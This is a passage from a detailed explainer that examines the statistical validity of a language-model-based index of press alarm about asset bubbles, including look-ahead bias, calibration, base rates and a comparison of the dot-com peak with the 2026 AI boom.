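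If the economists fitted the model to the 22 bubbles, they chose numbers such as *a* and *b* to make the probability high during those episodes and low at other times. The 97% would then mean that months with scores like these almost always belonged to a bubble on the list, which is closer to how most readers would understand it. But a good result on the same episodes would be much weaker evidence that the model works, because the economists would have adjusted it to produce that result.

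Even useless indices can look good if researchers try enough of them. If 20 indices flagged bubbles at random, each with a 50% chance of flagging any given one, an average index would flag 11 of the 22. The best would typically flag about 15, and a researcher who reported only that one could claim to have caught more than two-thirds of the bubbles.

The standard protection is to fit a model on some of the data and test it on the rest. *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (Atsiwo, 2025) uses a version of this for the S&P 500. It dates the bubbles with a statistical test on prices, measures the mood of financial news, and trains a model to predict the bubble periods from the news and economic data. It then checks the model with k-fold validation, which divides the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining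 part, and repeats this until each part has served as the test.

With 22 historical episodes, the natural way to test the model would be to leave out one whole bubble at a time. Leaving out random months would make the test too easy, because a model fitted to February and April 2000 could easily predict March. Some episodes would still be related, since neighbouring countries often have bubbles at the same time, but leaving out whole episodes would be much better than testing on the data used for fitting.

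The economists could have calibrated their model on the 22 bubbles without showing that it is well calibrated. Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers to fit past data. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities turn out to be right, so that, for example, a bubble exists in 97% of the months it rates at 97%.

Twenty-two bubbles are too few to show that a reading of 97% is accurate. Even if a model had given 97% on 22 separate occasions and a bubble had existed every time, its true success rate could still be as low as 87% by the usual statistical standard. Counting months instead of bubbles wouldn't help much, because the months of one bubble are all evidence about the same event. The high reading could still be right, but the difference between 97% and, say, 90% doesn't mean much.

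The implied crash probability is easier to check, because researchers can see whether prices collapsed in the six months after each reading. A crude calibration would multiply every reading by 0.285, lowering the average from 20% to the actual crash frequency of 5.7% and the minimum to about 3.4%. This would correct the general exaggeration but would not make the index any better at distinguishing dangerous months from safe ones, because the months would stay in the same order.

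### Look-ahead bias in the language model

Language models learn from text that includes many histories of the 1929 crash and the dot-com bubble. When a model scores an August 1929 article about loans to stockbrokers, the score may reflect what historians wrote later as well as what the journalist wrote that week. The index would then seem to show that the press saw the crash coming, when some of that foresight came from the model's training. The problem is likely to be worst for famous bubbles, which are the ones a list of known bubbles contains.

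The researchers Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa found direct evidence that this can happen. They gave a language model transcripts of calls between companies and investors from autumn 2019 and asked it to predict the risks the companies faced. Some of its answers mentioned Covid-19, which nobody could have known about at the time. Sarkar and Vafa also argue that telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent this.

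However, background knowledge can also make a model's results worse. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin had GPT-3.5 rate news headlines about companies, once with the company names and once without them, and simulated trading on the ratings. In the years covered by the model's training, the results were better without the names, although removing them should have hurt the results if the model had been benefiting from hindsight. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its ratings of the news.

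The "crying wolf" result also suggests that the language model didn't rely heavily on hindsight. If it had, it would have given quiet months a crash probability close to zero, but no month in the series has a probability that low. Weaker hindsight could still matter, because the index works by comparing bubble months with normal months. A few extra points in famous bubbles could make it look considerably more accurate than it is.

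Hindsight about older bubbles could have made the AI probability too low. The language model cannot have learned how the AI boom ends if the boom was still going when the model's training stopped, so hindsight can't have raised the September 2026 score in the way it could have raised the scores of past bubbles. If normal months average 20 points and real bubbles average 26, but hindsight raises the scores of past bubbles to 30, a model fitted to those inflated scores would place the halfway point between normal and bubble at 25 instead of 23. A score of 26 in 2026 would then look borderline, although it is the average for a real bubble scored without hindsight.

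The accounts of the study include no reply from the economists to this objection. The economists could test for the bias by removing names and dates from a sample of articles and scoring them again. This would work less well for some articles. An 1845 report on railway shares would be hard to disguise because the prose style alone would give away the period.

A more thorough solution would be a language model trained without any later texts. A University of Zurich team that includes Hans-Joachim Voth, the historian who doubts that German shares were in a bubble in 1927, has been building models from texts written before fixed dates such as 1913. Such a model could score articles about Wall Street in the 1920s without any influence from accounts of the crash, though its training texts would still cover how the Railway Mania ended. It would also be much smaller than the leading commercial models,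 so it might interpret more articles incorrectly. Even so, if its scores showed nearly as much alarm in 1929 as a modern model's do, that would remove most of the worry about hindsight for that episode.

### 170 years of changing language

Financial language has changed a great deal since 1843. Victorian writers often used "speculation" for ordinary trading in cotton or grain, and "inflation" could mean an excess of paper money or credit rather than a rise in the cost of living. They wrote about "pressure" in the money market where a modern journalist might write about a credit squeeze. A language model trained mostly on recent text could misread routine Victorian reports as alarmed, or miss alarm that a reader in 1845 would have noticed at once.

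Wagner and Metzler found a modern example of this problem. FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, rated too many Reddit posts as neutral and missed irony and slang. ChatGPT 5.1, a much larger general model, did better. This gives some reason to hope that large models can also handle Victorian prose, although they train mainly on recent internet text, which includes Reddit slang but not the leading articles of the 1840s.

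Errors that drift slowly over the decades are a bigger problem than constant errors, which would mostly cancel out. If old-fashioned wording added 4 points to every score before 1914, ordinary Victorian months would look mildly speculative compared with the full 170 years, and modern months would look too calm. Comparing each month with the previous 20 years instead would remove most of this drift, but it would also remove part of any boom that built up slowly, making the index less sensitive to long bubbles.

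Recent changes in how journalists use the word "bubble" probably matter most for the AI reading. They have used it very freely since the dot-com crash and the housing crisis, so an article that mentions an AI bubble in 2026 may express less conviction than one that called technology shares a bubble in 1999. If the language model gives both articles the same score, the index will overstate how alarmed the press is now.

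Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021), in *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, studied seven million *New York Times* articles from a period of 150 years. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how often they appear together, and steered it towards stories that Shiller had identified, such as panics and stock bubbles. Their estimation is designed to deal with both look-ahead bias and changes in the meaning of words. A standard way to do this is to refit the model at regular intervals, using only articles from the preceding years. The model then interprets "mania" as journalists used it at the time, and nothing written after a crash can affect the scores from before it.

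A topic model is much cruder than a modern language model. It can't distinguish a warning about a bubble from an article that dismisses the idea, and it can't detect sarcasm. But it uses only the texts that researchers give it, so they can be sure its results don't depend on hindsight. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis could run one on the same *Economist* archive as a check. If it also found unusual alarm before the peaks of the known bubbles, hindsight could not explain the result. If only the language model's scores rose, it would be hard to tell how much of the foresight came from the journalists.

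## How well the index recognises past bubbles

The archive covers about 170 years, or 2,040 months. According to CFi, a major collapse followed within six months 5.7% of the time, or after about 116 of those months. The magazine's articles implied an average probability of 20%, which would have been right if collapses had followed about 408 months. The implied probability never fell below 12%, more than twice the actual rate.

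Those 116 months represent far fewer than 116 collapses, because each collapse is counted for all six months before it. If the collapses were well spaced, there were about 19, or one every nine years. The tone of the articles would have been appropriate for about 68. None of the press accounts gives the size of fall that counts as a major collapse. A lower threshold would mean more collapses and make journalists look less alarmist.

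Taking the implied probabilities literally would have produced poor forecasts. A common scoring method counts a collapse as 1 and no collapse as 0, then squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 5.7% every month would have given an average score of 0.054, while forecasting 20% every month would have given 0.074, which is over a third worse.

### Why exaggerated warnings can still be useful

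Press warnings can overstate the risk of a collapse and still show when that risk is higher. Suppose the articles implied a 35% chance of collapse in the 204 months with the strongest warnings and about 18% in the other 1,836, which gives the reported average of 20%. Suppose also that collapses followed 35 of those 204 months and 81 of the others, 116 in total. The implied chance would then be about twice the actual rate in the strong-warning months (35% against 17%) and four times the actual rate in the rest (18% against 4.4%). But a collapse would still be about four times as likely after a strong-warning month.

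This works only if the magazine prints more warnings for reasons connected with overpricing. It might also print more because a new editor is a pessimist, or because prices have just fallen and people are frightened.

### What the 74% measures

The main figure for the index's accuracy is 74%, but the two sources that give it explain it differently. CFi reports that the index detected the signal in 74% of bubble periods when journalists were much more worried than usual. Techkoll reports that the index was higher during a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, and in 94% for the dot-com bubble.

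Techkoll's version is probably right. The 74% can't be a share of the 22 bubbles, because 16 would be 73% and 17 would be 77%. The 94% can't be a share of bubbles either, because the dot-com bubble is a single episode. CFi's version can be right only if "periods" means months. Wilkins presents the 94% as the index's bubble probability before the dot-com crash, but Sputnik reports that the main model read 92% at the dot-com peak, so Wilkins may have mistaken the comparison figure for a probability.

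The area under the curve, or AUC, is based on comparing every bubble month with every normal month. It is the percentage of these comparisons in which the bubble month has the higher reading. An index no better than chance would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

The share of bubbles caught is a different measure because it depends on how high a reading must be to count as an alarm. Suppose five normal months have readings of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30, and four bubble months have readings of 19, 21, 25 and 32. If each bubble month is paired with each normal month, the bubble month has the higher reading in 15 of the 20 pairs, or 75%. The table shows the results of setting the alarm at different levels.

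| Alarm level | Bubble months caught | False alarms in normal months |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Above 24 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Above 31 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

The same index can catch between a quarter and all of the bubble months while the share of comparisons stays at 75%. The two readings also differ in the score expected by chance. An index that flagged 74% of all months at random would catch about 74% of bubble months, so under CFi's reading the figure can't show how well the index performs without the number of false alarms. Under Techkoll's reading, 74% is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

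A score of 74% is still modest. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, the average reading in bubble months is only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average in normal months, so the two groups overlap a lot. An alarm that goes off in 10% of normal months would catch only about 35% of bubble months, and catching 74% of them would mean false alarms in about 40% of normal months. The index scored 94% for the dot-com bubble, and at that score an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 82% of bubble months.

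With only 22 bubbles, the 74% is uncertain. Suppose the share of comparisons varies from bubble to bubble with a standard deviation of 20 points. If all 22 are independent, the true average is likely to be between about 65% and 83%. If overlaps between countries leave the equivalent of 12 independent bubbles, the range widens to about 61% to 87%. Neither range includes 50%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result, but it could still be explained by bubble dates that favour the index or by a language model whose training data includes how the bubbles ended.

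Early warnings could also lower the score. The post *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* reports that press talk of a bubble in the internet company Yahoo intensified about a year before its shares peaked. After the bubble burst, the share of articles treating Yahoo as a bubble stock was about half its level in 1997 and 1998. If *The Economist* followed this pattern, its warnings would have been most useful early on, and the index would look weak in months close to the peak.

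### Hits, misses and false alarms

In the sentence Wilkins quotes, Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis name three successes for the index: the dot-com bubble, the savings and loan crisis and the housing boom before the global financial crisis. The first two are American, the third probably is too, and all three date from 1980 or later. They are separate enough to count as independent episodes, but they cover only a small part of a study of ten countries and 170 years.

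No press account names a bubble that the index missed. According to Techkoll, the Railway Mania is among the 22, but the economists don't mention it in their sentence about the index's successes. That sentence only gives examples, so the omission doesn't show that the index missed it.

The rule for counting a hit could matter more than the index itself. Suppose a bubble counts as caught if the alarm goes off in at least one of its months. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of months would then catch a three-year bubble 84% of the time, and the savings and loan crisis, which lasted about 13 years, almost every time. Real alarms tend to cluster, which lowers these chances, but long bubbles are still much easier to catch than short ones.

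The accounts give no count of false alarms either. One useful method would be to count each scare once, since ten high readings in a row during one year's scare are a single mistake.

All of these successes came in hindsight. The economists scored the old articles with a modern language model, which could draw on later knowledge, and they already knew which episodes had become famous.

### Crashes after readings above 40% to 50%

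Sputnik makes the strongest claim for the index, that crashes followed every time it rose above 40% to 50%. If so, the index gave no false alarms at that level. The two lower readings for September 2026, at about 40%, would also be less comforting, provided that they use the same scale as the threshold.

Sputnik doesn't report how many times the index crossed the threshold, and a perfect record is weaker evidence when there were few crossings. If there were three, the true crash rate after a crossing could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. With five crossings it could be as low as 55%, and with ten, 74%. High readings in neighbouring months would count as one crossing, so even a few hundred months above the threshold might amount to only a handful of independent cases.

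Saying that a collapse "followed" a warning also requires a time limit. If major collapses came at random about once every nine years, the chance of one following any given month would be about 43% within five years and about two-thirds within ten, so a warning that comes true within ten years has beaten chance by much less than it seems.

The threshold may also have been chosen partly with hindsight. In the small example above, setting the alarm just above the highest normal reading produced one hit and no false alarms. A researcher can do this with almost any index after seeing the results, as long as the highest reading belongs to a bubble. The threshold is a range rather than a single number, which suggests that somebody read it off a chart afterwards. A fair test would set the threshold using, say, the articles before 1950 and then count crossings after that date.

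Some evidence also suggests that not every bubble ends in a crash. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), a paper on mathematical models of bubbles, cites preliminary work by Johansen and Sornette in which about a third of bubbles ended smoothly. If that is right, crashes would follow only about two-thirds of the bubbles detected by a perfect index. Five crashes in a row would happen about 13% of the time, and ten in a row would be very unlikely. A perfect record over many crossings would therefore suggest that the list of bubbles favours those that crashed, that the time limit was generous, or that the index responds to something more specific than overpricing.

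According to Techkoll, the economists themselves say that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. This makes it hard to justify using the threshold as a crash forecast.

### Forecasting the Nasdaq

The study also compares the index with later returns on the technology-heavy Nasdaq, a useful test because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of bubbles. Techkoll reports that high readings were followed by lower returns over the next 12 to 24 months. CFi reports that the index cut the error in forecasts of 12-month returns by 11%.

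Such a test usually starts with an equation like this:

*r* = *α* + *β* × *I* + *e*

Here *r* is the return over the next 12 months, *I* is this month's index reading, and *e* is the part of the return that the equation does not predict. If high readings come before poor returns, *β* is negative. The researcher then compares the equation's errors with those from a simpler forecast, usually the average past return.

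An 11% improvement would be respectable, since share returns are hard to predict, but the forecasts would still be poor. If the typical error was 25 percentage points, an 11% cut would reduce it to about 22, or only to about 23.6 if the 11% refers to squared errors, which researchers often report.

The Nasdaq began in 1971, so this test can use only the last part of the archive. The roughly 500 months from then until 2013 contain only about 42 separate 12-month periods, or about 21 for 24-month returns. Separate periods matter because forecasts made in neighbouring months cover almost the same time.

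The dot-com crash alone could produce the whole improvement. For example, a set of 40 yearly forecasts with a typical error of 25 points has a total squared error of 25,000. The Nasdaq lost about 60% in the year after March 2000, so a simple forecast of a 10% gain would have a squared error of 4,900 for that year. If using the index changed that forecast to a 13% loss, the squared error would fall to 2,209. That reduction is nearly 11% of the total, with no improvement in the other 39 years. The economists could check this by leaving out 1999 to 2002 and seeing how much of the 11% remains.

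CFi doesn't specify whether the forecasts used only information available at the time. If the economists fitted *α* and *β* to the whole period, some improvement was guaranteed, because adding a variable to an equation of this kind can't worsen its fit to the same data. With 40 independent years, a useless index would cut the squared error by 11% or more about 4% of the time. In a real-time test, *α* and *β* for the 2000 forecast would be estimated from earlier years only. Those years included no crash like the one that was coming, so the forecast would probably have been much less gloomy.

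### How the base rate changes what a high reading means

Even a good alarm is wrong most of the time if the thing it detects is rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows by how much:

*P*(bubble | high) = *P*(high | bubble) × *P*(bubble) / [*P*(high | bubble) × *P*(bubble) + *P*(high | normal) × *P*(normal)]

The vertical bar means "given". *P*(bubble) is the base rate, the share of all months that belong to a bubble, and *P*(high | bubble) is the share of bubble months with a high reading.

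The alarm described earlier goes off in 35% of bubble months and 10% of normal months. If bubbles fill 10% of the 2,040 months, it goes off in about 71 of the 204 bubble months and about 184 of the 1,836 normal months. Only 71 of the 255 alarms, or 28%, are correct.

The base rate could be much lower or higher than 10%. *The trouble with calling market bubbles*, by the investment platform Endowus, cites a Yale study that counted a bubble when a stock market doubled and then lost most of the gain within five years. By that rule, bubbles made up 0.3% to 1.4% of market periods in 21 developed countries over 115 years. But if the 22 bubbles in the London Business School–Cambridge study lasted three years each and never overlapped, they would fill 66 of the 170 years, or 39%. Much of the gap arises because the Yale figure is for one market at a time, while the 39% is the chance of a bubble in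 any kind of asset in any of ten countries.

| Share of months in a bubble | Chance of a bubble after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 39% | 69% |

Using the index to judge a particular market, such as American AI shares, requires a base rate for that market. The 39% figure includes the chance of a property boom in another country.

A 97% probability of a bubble requires far stronger evidence than this alarm provides. The reading would have to be about 290 times as common in bubble months as in normal ones if the base rate is 10%, or about 50 times as common if it is 39%. If readings in bubble and normal months follow bell curves as far apart as the 74% implies, a single month's reading would need to be nearly seven standard deviations above the average for normal months to reach 97% from a base rate of 10%.

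The 97% could be right, because the dynamic factor model may separate bubble months from normal months much better than one would expect from the 74%, and it can build up evidence over a long run of high readings. But each new month adds less evidence than it would if the months were independent, so the jump from a 74% index to a 97% bubble probability needs an explanation.

### How much 22 episodes can show

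Using Bayes' rule requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and 22 episodes are too few to estimate either precisely. If the index had recognised 16 of the 22, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 87%. If the episodes overlapped so much that they amounted to only 12 independent bubbles, and the index had recognised nine of those, the range would be about 47% to 91%.

Uncertainty about false alarms probably matters more. Suppose the index had raised five separate false alarms in 170 years. Because chance affects the count, the long-run average for such a period could be as low as two or as high as 12. With 16 correct alarms, the chance that a new alarm is genuine would be 89% if the average were two false alarms and 57% if it were 12. To justify a ratio of 290 to 1, the economists would need to know how often a reading that extreme occurs in normal times, but it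 might occur in only one or two normal months in the entire archive.

Adding more articles wouldn't solve this, because there are too few bubbles. Including smaller ones would help. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009) tried to diagnose bubbles in major asset classes before they ended, and to predict when they would end more accurately than chance. The researchers recorded three forecasts in a first release dated 2 November 2009. They looked for bubbles that might end within about six months, the planned gap between releases, and expected to find mostly moderate bubbles, which are much more common than great ones.

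Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis could run a similar test by fixing the alarm level and the definition of a crash in advance, then publishing monthly readings for individual countries and industries. Another bubble the size of the dot-com bubble might be decades away, but smaller booms could produce a useful number of hits and false alarms much sooner.

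## March 2000 and September 2026 compared

The index detects the dot-com bubble better than any other episode, and most accounts of the study compare that bubble with the AI boom. The dot-com bubble began around 1995, when the public started using the web and investors started buying shares in internet companies that had never made a profit. The Nasdaq Composite, which tracks nearly every share listed on the Nasdaq exchange, began that year at about 750. It rose by 86% in 1999 alone and closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, almost seven times its level at the start of 1995.

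Pets.com, an online pet shop, is the usual example of what investors would buy during the dot-com bubble. The company raised tens of millions of dollars from the public while it was losing money, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal. It listed in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

Some of the most prominent warnings came shortly after the market peaked. On 20 March 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the American financial weekly *Barron's* ran a cover story that asked when the internet bubble would burst and guessed that it would happen before the end of the year, according to *The warning signs the AI bubble is about to burst* (Field, 2025). That day, shares in MicroStrategy, a software company that had just admitted overstating its results, lost about 60% of their value. A monthly index combines articles from before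 and after the peak, so its figure for March 2000 doesn't purely measure foresight.

### The fall and the recovery

The Nasdaq reached its lowest close, 1,114.11, on 9 October 2002. The fall from the peak was

(5,048.62 − 1,114.11) / 5,048.62 = 0.779

or 77.9%, which many writers shorten to 77%. The result depends on using the lowest day. Fast Data Science's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, a post on a company blog, gives 1,331 for October 2002, which is close to where the index ended the month and would make the fall 74%.

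Max Viltovsky's article for the Russian site Lifehacker, *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху*, dates the bursting of the bubble to 2002, but by then the market was reaching the bottom of a fall that had begun two and a half years earlier. Viltovsky and The Intellectualist both put the lost market value at about $5 trillion. That is consistent with the index's 77.9% fall if the companies were worth about $6.4 trillion at the peak.

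An index has to rise by 353% to recover from a fall that deep. The Nasdaq closed above its old peak on 23 April 2015, more than 15 years after reaching it. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 40% by then, so the recovery in real terms, excluding dividends, took until early 2018.

### The readings on the two dates

| Model | March 2000 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 92% | 97% |
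| Second model | Not reported | About 40% |
| Third model | Not reported | About 40% |

The better figure for March 2000 is 92%, although it rests on one short report from Sputnik. The 94% that Wilkins gives for the period leading up to the dot-com crash is probably the share of comparisons that Techkoll reports, since it would be quite a coincidence for both measures to be exactly 94%. Wilkins's figure could still be correct if it and Sputnik's describe different months, such as December 1999 and March 2000.

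The missing March 2000 readings for the other two models matter more than the difference between 92% and 94%. If those readings were also about 40%, all three models indicate that the press was as alarmed in September 2026 as at the dot-com peak, and two of them never give very high readings. If the missing readings were 85%, two of the three models gave the AI boom a much lower reading than the dot-com boom, and the headline comparison holds for only one model.

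The press accounts don't settle this. Sputnik reports that all three readings are high by historical standards and that several indicators are close to or above their dot-com levels, but it doesn't say which ones. It also calls the 97% the most pessimistic estimate and not a consensus among academics. The Swedish outlet EFN's remark that 40% is far above the historical average is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the average covers 170 years of mostly quiet months. A reading several times the average can still be half the March 2000 level.

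A well-calibrated model's average probability should equal the share of months that belong to a bubble. If the 22 bubbles filled 39% of the months, as in the earlier calculation, a reading of 40% would be about average. If 40% is far above average, as EFN says, either bubble months make up much less than 39% of the total or the two models usually give probabilities that are too low.

### How much 97% differs from 92%

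A 92% probability is odds of 11.5 to 1 in favour of a bubble, and 97% is about 32 to 1, nearly three times as high. But when probabilities are this close to certainty, small differences in the underlying scores produce large differences in odds.

In the logistic formula from the earlier example, with its invented constants *a* = −5 and *b* = 3, the hidden factor would have to be 2.48 standard deviations above its average to give March 2000's 92%, and 2.83 to give September 2026's 97%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If the model's estimate of the factor is typically off by 0.3 standard deviations in any one month, the March 2000 reading could easily be anything from 82% to 97%, and the September 2026 reading anything from 93% to 99%. Nobody could then say with confidence in which month the factor was higher.

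The two months also occupy different places in their booms. People single out March 2000 because prices peaked then, whereas September 2026 is just the last month in the data. If the hidden factor moves slowly, its highest dot-com reading may have come months after the price peak, when the magazine was full of articles about losses. In that case, 97% might not be a record. A chart covering 1995 to 2002 would make a much better comparison than one month from each boom.

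### Why the 2026 reading was high

The press accounts list the kinds of language that count towards the index, but they don't break down the September reading by kind or name any article that raised it. Journalism from that summer could have raised all of the scores.

The press reported official warnings and plenty of enthusiasm about AI. On 19 August, *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) covered an analysis by economists at the bank. A page of Fortune headlines includes a July estimate by SoftBank's chief executive that meeting demand for AI would take $5 trillion a year, and a denial by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the chip boom would end soon. The headline about Huang describes his claim that this time is different as the "infamous phrase". A language model could reasonably score that article for both euphoria, because of what Huang said,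 and worry, because of how the journalist framed it.

Other writers were openly pessimistic. On 8 September, Weldon's (2026) *Is the AI bubble about to go “pop”* introduced AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that brought excitement, huge investment and then economic disaster. None of these articles appeared in *The Economist*, so they show the mood of the press but not necessarily what the index measured.

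Some of this alarm repeated earlier warnings. The Irish Times' *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* (2026) uses that history to argue for staying invested. The S&P 500 more than tripled between the end of 2014 and the end of 2025, so anyone who sold American shares at the first warning missed large gains. A warning repeated every year shouldn't move an index that looks for changes in alarm, but it could still move this one if more journalists wrote about it in 2026 than in earlier years. If the economists used several publications to extend the series past 2013, the data might also count one ECB report as many separate warnings.

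The timing is more favourable to the index. A photo caption in The Irish Times describes American shares rising towards all-time highs in August, led by technology, and the sharp falls seem to have come in the autumn. The September reading therefore probably wasn't a reaction to a crash, though a high reading in November would have been. It may have been a reaction to the highs, because editors commission articles about whether shares are overpriced when prices reach records.

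### The dot-com bubble as a template

A rival explanation for the high reading is that journalists learned a story in 2000 and now tell it about every boom. There are plenty of signs of this habit. Field opened an article about AI shares in August 2025 with the *Barron's* cover from 2000. Knowledge at Wharton compares AI with different kinds of bubble, including one modeled on tulips and another on dot-coms. Krugman compared his verdict on AI with his earlier one on housing. Journalists writing in 1999 could draw on 1929 or Japan, but they had no recent technology bubble that most of their readers remembered.

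The habit wouldn't have to be very strong to matter. In the same invented example, if the habit added half a standard deviation to the hidden factor in 2026, removing its effect would lower the bubble probability from 97% to 88%. If it added a full standard deviation, removing its effect would lower the probability to 62%.

However, the template explains a high level of alarm better than it explains a rise. Journalists could have made the dot-com comparison at any time during the AI boom, and Field was using it more than a year before September 2026. If the index climbed a lot during that year, something else must have changed. The template would be a much more plausible cause if the index had been near 97% ever since the boom began. High readings during both the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 and the technology share boom of 2021, in months when journalists were making the same comparison,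 would also suggest that the index now responds to the comparison as much as to the market. The press accounts don't give the index's values for any of those years.

Owen Lamont, the finance scholar who put the chance of a bubble at 70%, relies on other evidence and also became more worried during 2026. In January he had answered "not yet", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. He looks for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, companies selling many new shares, and an influx of new investors. Lichtenberg reports that Lamont now sees all four, and that one of the big changes was the "smart money" getting out of stocks. Lamont's assessment is probably the best reason to think that the high reading reflects more than press habits, because share sales don't depend on how journalists tell stories.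 His assessment isn't fully independent of the press, though, since news coverage may also influence him.

The template may also make journalists better at their job. Someone who watched unprofitable companies go public in 1999 may notice sooner when it happens again. The template is a problem only if journalists apply it to booms that don't deserve it. The economists could estimate its effect by deleting every sentence in the recent articles that mentions an earlier bubble and scoring the articles again. If the reading stayed above 90%, the template would be very unlikely to be the main cause.

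### What a similar reading does not imply

Strong warnings have come before falls of very different sizes. The Nasdaq fell by 77.9% after 2000, while national house prices fell by 27% after the American housing boom, which the index also flagged.

The two booms differ in company earnings, which partly determine how far AI shares could fall. Fast Data Science notes that newly listed companies drove the boom of 1999, and cites four faculty members at the business school INSEAD who broadly agreed that AI was not yet a bubble, because share prices had grown roughly in line with earnings. They also worried about circular financing, in which technology companies invest in AI developers that are also their customers. Some of the earnings would then depend on the boom itself. If earnings fell by 40% and investors also paid 25% less for each dollar of earnings, share prices would fall by 55%. If earnings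 held up and investors paid 25% less for them, share prices would fall by only 25%.

A reading for AI shares as a group is also a poor guide to any one company. Pets.com shareholders lost nearly everything. Amazon's shares fell by 94% between late 1999 and late 2001 and took almost ten years to recover, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that they are now 41 times as high as at their dot-com peak. Somebody who bought at that peak and never sold has earned about 15% a year, more than the 8% that investors in the earlier example required, so by the fundamental-value formula Amazon was cheap even then. Few people would have guessed this in 2001, and an investor who bought the whole Nasdaq at its peak had no price gain over the next 15 years. CFi reports that the researchers consider AI hugely productive, but point out that investors are still working out what it is worth and that many heavily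 funded internet companies did not survive.

The match also doesn't show that September 2026 was close to a peak. *The Economist* published a leader called "America's bubble economy" in April 1998, when the Nasdaq stood at about 1,870. The Nasdaq then rose another 170% before it began to fall. It was back below 1,870 by the spring of 2001, so the magazine was eventually right, but readers who acted on the article missed two years of gains. An index built from the magazine may well have been high in 1998 too, and a 97% reading could occur at that stage of a boom as easily as in March 2000.

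### Prices since September

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Many American shares approach all-time highs |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists at $83 and closes about 17% higher, at about $97 |
| Within a week of listing | Anthropic falls below $83 |
| 27 November | Nvidia is about 48% below its peak, and the Nasdaq is well down |
| 4 December | Anthropic is about 45% above its offer price, at about $120 |

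AI shares had fallen sharply by late November. On 23 November, Krugman compared the fall to the moment when a cartoon character looks down and sees that nothing is holding him up. Four days later, CFi reported that Nvidia was about 48% below its peak. CFi doesn't give the date of that peak or a figure for the Nasdaq, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came after September or how far it had spread beyond Nvidia.

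Shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell and then rose sharply after its listing, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. The company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. Thomas Terrats reported in *Fortune* that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, a drop of at least 14% from the first close. By 4 December, the magazine reported, they were about 45% above the offer price. That recovery suggests investors were not abandoning everything connected with AI. In an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler report that booms predict volatility better than they predict crashes, which fits these swings.

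All this is weak evidence about the September reading, because a fall of about 48%, though large, is not unusual for Nvidia. Its shares fell by 56% in late 2018 and by 66% between November 2021 and October 2022, and they reached new highs after both falls.

A fall like this one would do little to show which model is right, even if such falls were clearly more likely in a bubble. If they happened 30% of the time in a bubble and 10% of the time otherwise, someone who started with a 97% probability of a bubble should move to 99%, and someone who started with 40% should move to 67%. The fall would have had a 29% chance under the dynamic factor model and an 18% chance under the other two, so it would favour the dynamic factor model by only about 1.6 to 1.

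The study's six-month window for a major collapse runs from the end of September 2026 to the end of March 2027, and only about a third of it had passed by early December. A collapse within the window would support the practical advice to prepare for one, but it would be weaker evidence for the 97% figure, which will take years of earnings data to test.

Price moves in the early months after a peak can mislead in both directions. The Nasdaq fell by 37% between 10 March and 23 May 2000, then gained about 35% by the middle of July. Many investors must have concluded that the worst was over. The lowest close came 31 months after the peak, which would be April 2029 if counted from September 2026.

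## What other studies of news coverage found

The London Business School–Cambridge index comes from a single magazine, but economists have also searched newspapers for signs of speculation and fear. *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) provides the closest comparison, a monthly index based on word counts from *The Times* of London. It used no language model, so a model's hindsight could not have affected the results.

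### Speculation in *The Times*

The researchers searched all 1,205,556 articles in the newspaper's business section for five word stems: "speculat", "bubble", "mania", "gambl" and "overtrad" ("overtrading" is an old word for speculation). An article got one point for each stem it contained, however often the stem appeared. The researchers then added up each month's points, divided the total by the number of words in that month's business section and multiplied by 10,000. A month with 40 points and 200,000 words would score 2.0. The long-run average score is 1.31.

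The scores fall into four periods.

| Period | Talk of speculation | Main explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1785 to about 1825 | Low, with brief spikes | Few organised markets, legal limits on companies, heavy war debt |
| About 1825 to 1890 | Highest | New stock exchanges, freer company law, falling government debt |
| About 1891 to 1967 | Very low | Cautious banks, then war debt and controls on lending |
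| About 1967 to 2019 | Rising until early 2007, then falling | Deregulation, then the financial crisis and tighter rules |

Quinn and colleagues call the low level of talk about speculation before 1914 a puzzle. For most of the rest, they emphasise government debt, which averaged 77% of GDP in the quarter of years with the most such talk and 161% in the quarter with the least. They suggest that heavily indebted governments steer savings towards their own bonds, leaving less for speculators.

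Several famous bubbles appear as spikes within these periods, including the railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s, the dot-com boom and the housing boom of 2005–07. But the index also jumped in 1830–31, when England had widespread unrest over electoral reform, and three times during the French Revolution. It had no large spike between 1891 and 1967, a period that includes the Wall Street boom of the 1920s, though a London newspaper had less reason to cover New York shares at length. These results moderately support the idea that unusually intense talk marks a bubble.

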